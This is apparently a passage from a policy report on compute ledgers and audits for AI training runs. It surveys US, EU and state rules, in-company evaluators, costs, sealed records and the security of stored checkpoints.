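The US government began to give cloud providers this role under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The order required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with fast internal connections that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier examples would have fallen just short, at 9.89 × 10^19 in a 16-bit format. The Commerce Department also proposed that US providers identify their foreign customers and report any who trained a very large model. American developers would have reported their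 own runs, but providers would not have filed matching reports. President Trump revoked the order before the proposed rules for providers took effect.

### Regulators and international bodies

A national regulator can compare records from companies that don't share them with each other, such as a developer, its chip supplier and its electricity company. It could also receive the fingerprints that show whether a developer has changed its ledger. To check the records, it would need engineers who can recognise an implausible training log. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. It also wants the centre to coordinate with industry to build a fully verifiable data centre.

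An international body would know less about each run, and a country could refuse it entry, as North Korea did to the IAEA. But countries could safely give it copies of the fingerprints. A government that wanted to help a domestic company rewrite its baseline would then have to explain why the new file didn't match the fingerprint held abroad.

It is probably best to divide the work. The developer would keep the ledger and checkpoints, providers would keep their own usage records, and the regulator would hold the fingerprints and the auditors' verdicts. Anyone falsifying the history of an old run on rented chips would then have to change records in at least three places.

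### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring entries for a compute ledger. Providers of general-purpose models must document the compute, time and energy used in training, the number of parameters and the main features of the data, and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, so the makers of many open-weight parent models do not have to document their compute.

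The EU's voluntary Code of Practice of 2025 includes a standard form for this documentation. On the form, developers explain how they calculated the compute and, if they modified a model already on the market, identify that model. Signatories agree to keep the documents for ten years after the model reaches the market and to protect them from unintended alterations, but this commitment offers little protection against deliberate ones. The Commission's separate template for a public summary of the training data also has a place to list the models that generated any synthetic data.

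The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to document models already on the market before August 2025, and a first baseline may depend on exactly those models. When the Code opened for signature, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so neither agreed to use the form.

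These documents describe models that companies place on the EU market. They may leave out an unreleased teacher model or an abandoned run. They also give total compute for each model rather than an account of every chip-hour, so an auditor could not use them to look for unreported computation.

### What US states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report with each new model. The report must include the developer's website, a contact method, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. It doesn't have to include a compute figure or name the parent model. The developer must work out whether its model is above the threshold but doesn't have to publish the calculation. A developer that redacts part of a published document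 must keep the original text for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither the act nor the California law requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Illinois will be the first state to require an independent audit. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency, and assesses its internal controls. The Act doesn't require the auditor to recalculate compute, although an auditor might need to do so for a model close to 10^26 operations.

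The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but the Act sets no such period for the logs behind the report. An auditor in 2031 might therefore be unable to repeat the test behind a 2028 report that found everything in order.

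Two other parts of the Act could help an auditor of growth. Privately held developers must list everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, which could expose a group that divides one training run among several firms, though the list wouldn't reveal links through contracts or loans. The Act also protects whistleblowers, but its main protections cover employees responsible for the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who knows that last year's run was smaller than the company claims might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

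The Act's penalties are small compared with the cost of training. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the chips for a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP cost about $210 million, so the maximum first penalty would add less than 0.5% to that cost.

California added two laws about AI auditors in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Senate Bill 813, it reports, establishes how outside organisations can assess AI models. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes its framework as voluntary. California therefore does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

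Audits may become more common. DLA Piper (2026) describes a discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large developers. A new Virginia law orders a study of a similar system. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor could not use it to compel a company to give access.

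### What a growth limit would still lack

The table compares the fields of a compute ledger with the information developers must already record. The European column includes the voluntary Code.

| Field | EU | California and Illinois | What a growth limit would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of a released model | Yes, with the method | Only whether it exceeds 10^26 | A much smaller margin of error than 30% |
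| Dates | Training time and release date | Release date | Start and end of every run |
| Parent models | Those already on the market | No | Unreleased parents, and the compute of each |
| Teacher models | Those that generated synthetic data | No | The compute used to train and run them |
| Chip-hours | No full account | No | Every job, including inference, and idle time |
| Checkpoints | No | No | Identifiers, fingerprints and the stored files |
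| Protection from later changes | From unintended ones | No | Fingerprints deposited during training |
| Outside check of the compute figures | At the Commission's discretion | No | A yearly audit of the ledger |

Developers could fill many of the gaps with records they probably already have, such as the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips. The law doesn't require them to keep those logs or to let an outsider compare them with the capacity of the whole cluster. None of these laws requires the unalterable storage or complete audit trail that US broker-dealers must have.

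Pending federal bills would do little to change this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on the risks of models that companies use internally, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues). These reports could help trace a teacher model by revealing that an unreleased model exists, but they would summarise its risks rather than its compute.

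### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. As Holland & Knight describe the plan, an organisation such as METR would have continuing, employee-like access to a company's internal systems, training processes and safety practices. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety procedures, report incidents as they happen and assess how its models behave. Amodei compares them to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks, though those supervisors have legal powers and the evaluators would need the company's consent.

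Access to training processes could include the job logs, but nobody listed adding up chip-hours or inspecting old checkpoints among the evaluators' tasks. "Employee-like" is also vague, because an employee who tests a finished model may have no access to the cluster's records. To audit growth, the evaluators would need the right to:

- read the list of chips and the job logs directly, without going through a company spokesperson
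- see the ledgers and audit notes of earlier years
- have the company load any stored checkpoint and re-run a segment they choose
- report a discrepancy to the regulator without the company's permission.

Even with these rights, evaluators who arrived in autumn 2026 couldn't watch a training run that ended in the spring, but they could copy its surviving logs and deposit fingerprints of its checkpoints. The companies could let them start at once because, according to Holland & Knight, this kind of arrangement needs no coordination between competitors and so avoids the antitrust problem. Evaluators who spend years inside a company may become too friendly with it, so a regulator should rotate them and have a different firm test some of their work.

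### What it would cost

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what it would cost to keep a compute ledger and audit it every year. The Institute for Progress proposes $84 million for all of the federal centre's work on AI.

Based on the figures used earlier, keeping and auditing the records would cost roughly $15 million for a leading developer whose largest run costs $210 million in chip time, or 7% of the cost of the run. Storing hourly checkpoints for three years would cost about $5.4 million, and re-running 17 one-hour segments would cost about $1.7 million. Staff would add $8 million if the work took 20 people at $400,000 each. The staffing figure is a guess, but the total would have to be several times higher to make a ledger unaffordable for such a company.

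Smaller developers would find it harder, because some of the work is the same whatever the size of the model. A developer whose largest run cost $2.1 million would spend more than a third of that amount on two such employees. The usual solution is to set a size cut-off. Illinois and California, for example, reserve their heaviest duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

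Revenue is a poor cut-off for a growth limit. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about $140 million of chip time at the same price, and a new company could pay for that with investors' money before it had any revenue. Illinois would not require an audit of this company, even though the company might be growing faster than any other developer. A cut-off in FLOP, such as the floor that a ratio rule needs anyway, would exempt small developers but still cover well-funded ones.

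### Secrets and stolen weights

A ledger would be valuable to competitors because it could show that a company had moved half its chips to reinforcement learning, or that its next model would be three times as large as the last. Fist and colleagues argue that publishing technical information about AI progress is less dangerous than companies fear, because most frontier developers in the United States and China probably know the industry-wide figures already. That argument is weaker for one company's current plans. Fist and colleagues also accept that some information should go only to the government. A growth limit would still work if the ledger were confidential and the verdict on compliance were published.

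A developer could also seal its detailed records and let an auditor open them only when something looks wrong. It would encrypt the files, deposit their fingerprints and split the key into three parts, held by the developer, the regulator and a court. Any two parts would open the files, so the developer couldn't block an investigation by losing its part, and the regulator couldn't read the files alone.

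Sealed records protect secrets well but make fraud harder to find, since nobody challenges a file that looks normal from outside. If a regulator opened 5% of the files at random each year, a single false file would have an 86% chance of staying sealed for three years. The auditor should always open the records of the run that sets a baseline, and should test a small part of every deposit to check that it contains real data. The rest could stay sealed unless there were discrepancies in the chip-hours or electricity bills.

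Stored weights are the most serious security problem. A thief who copied a checkpoint from the last days of training would have a model almost as good as the finished one, and a developer that keeps hourly checkpoints has many such copies to protect. Heim and colleagues think that a cloud provider with good security and a customer that follows best practices can probably stop most opportunistic attackers, but that these measures are almost certainly inadequate against hackers working for a state.

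The developer could reduce the risk of theft by keeping old checkpoints encrypted and offline, and by having auditors work at its site instead of taking copies. Keeping only the checkpoints for the segments that auditors choose to re-run would also leave far fewer files to steal. Weights usually become less attractive to thieves as newer models overtake them, so the risk is greatest in the first year, when auditors also most need the files.
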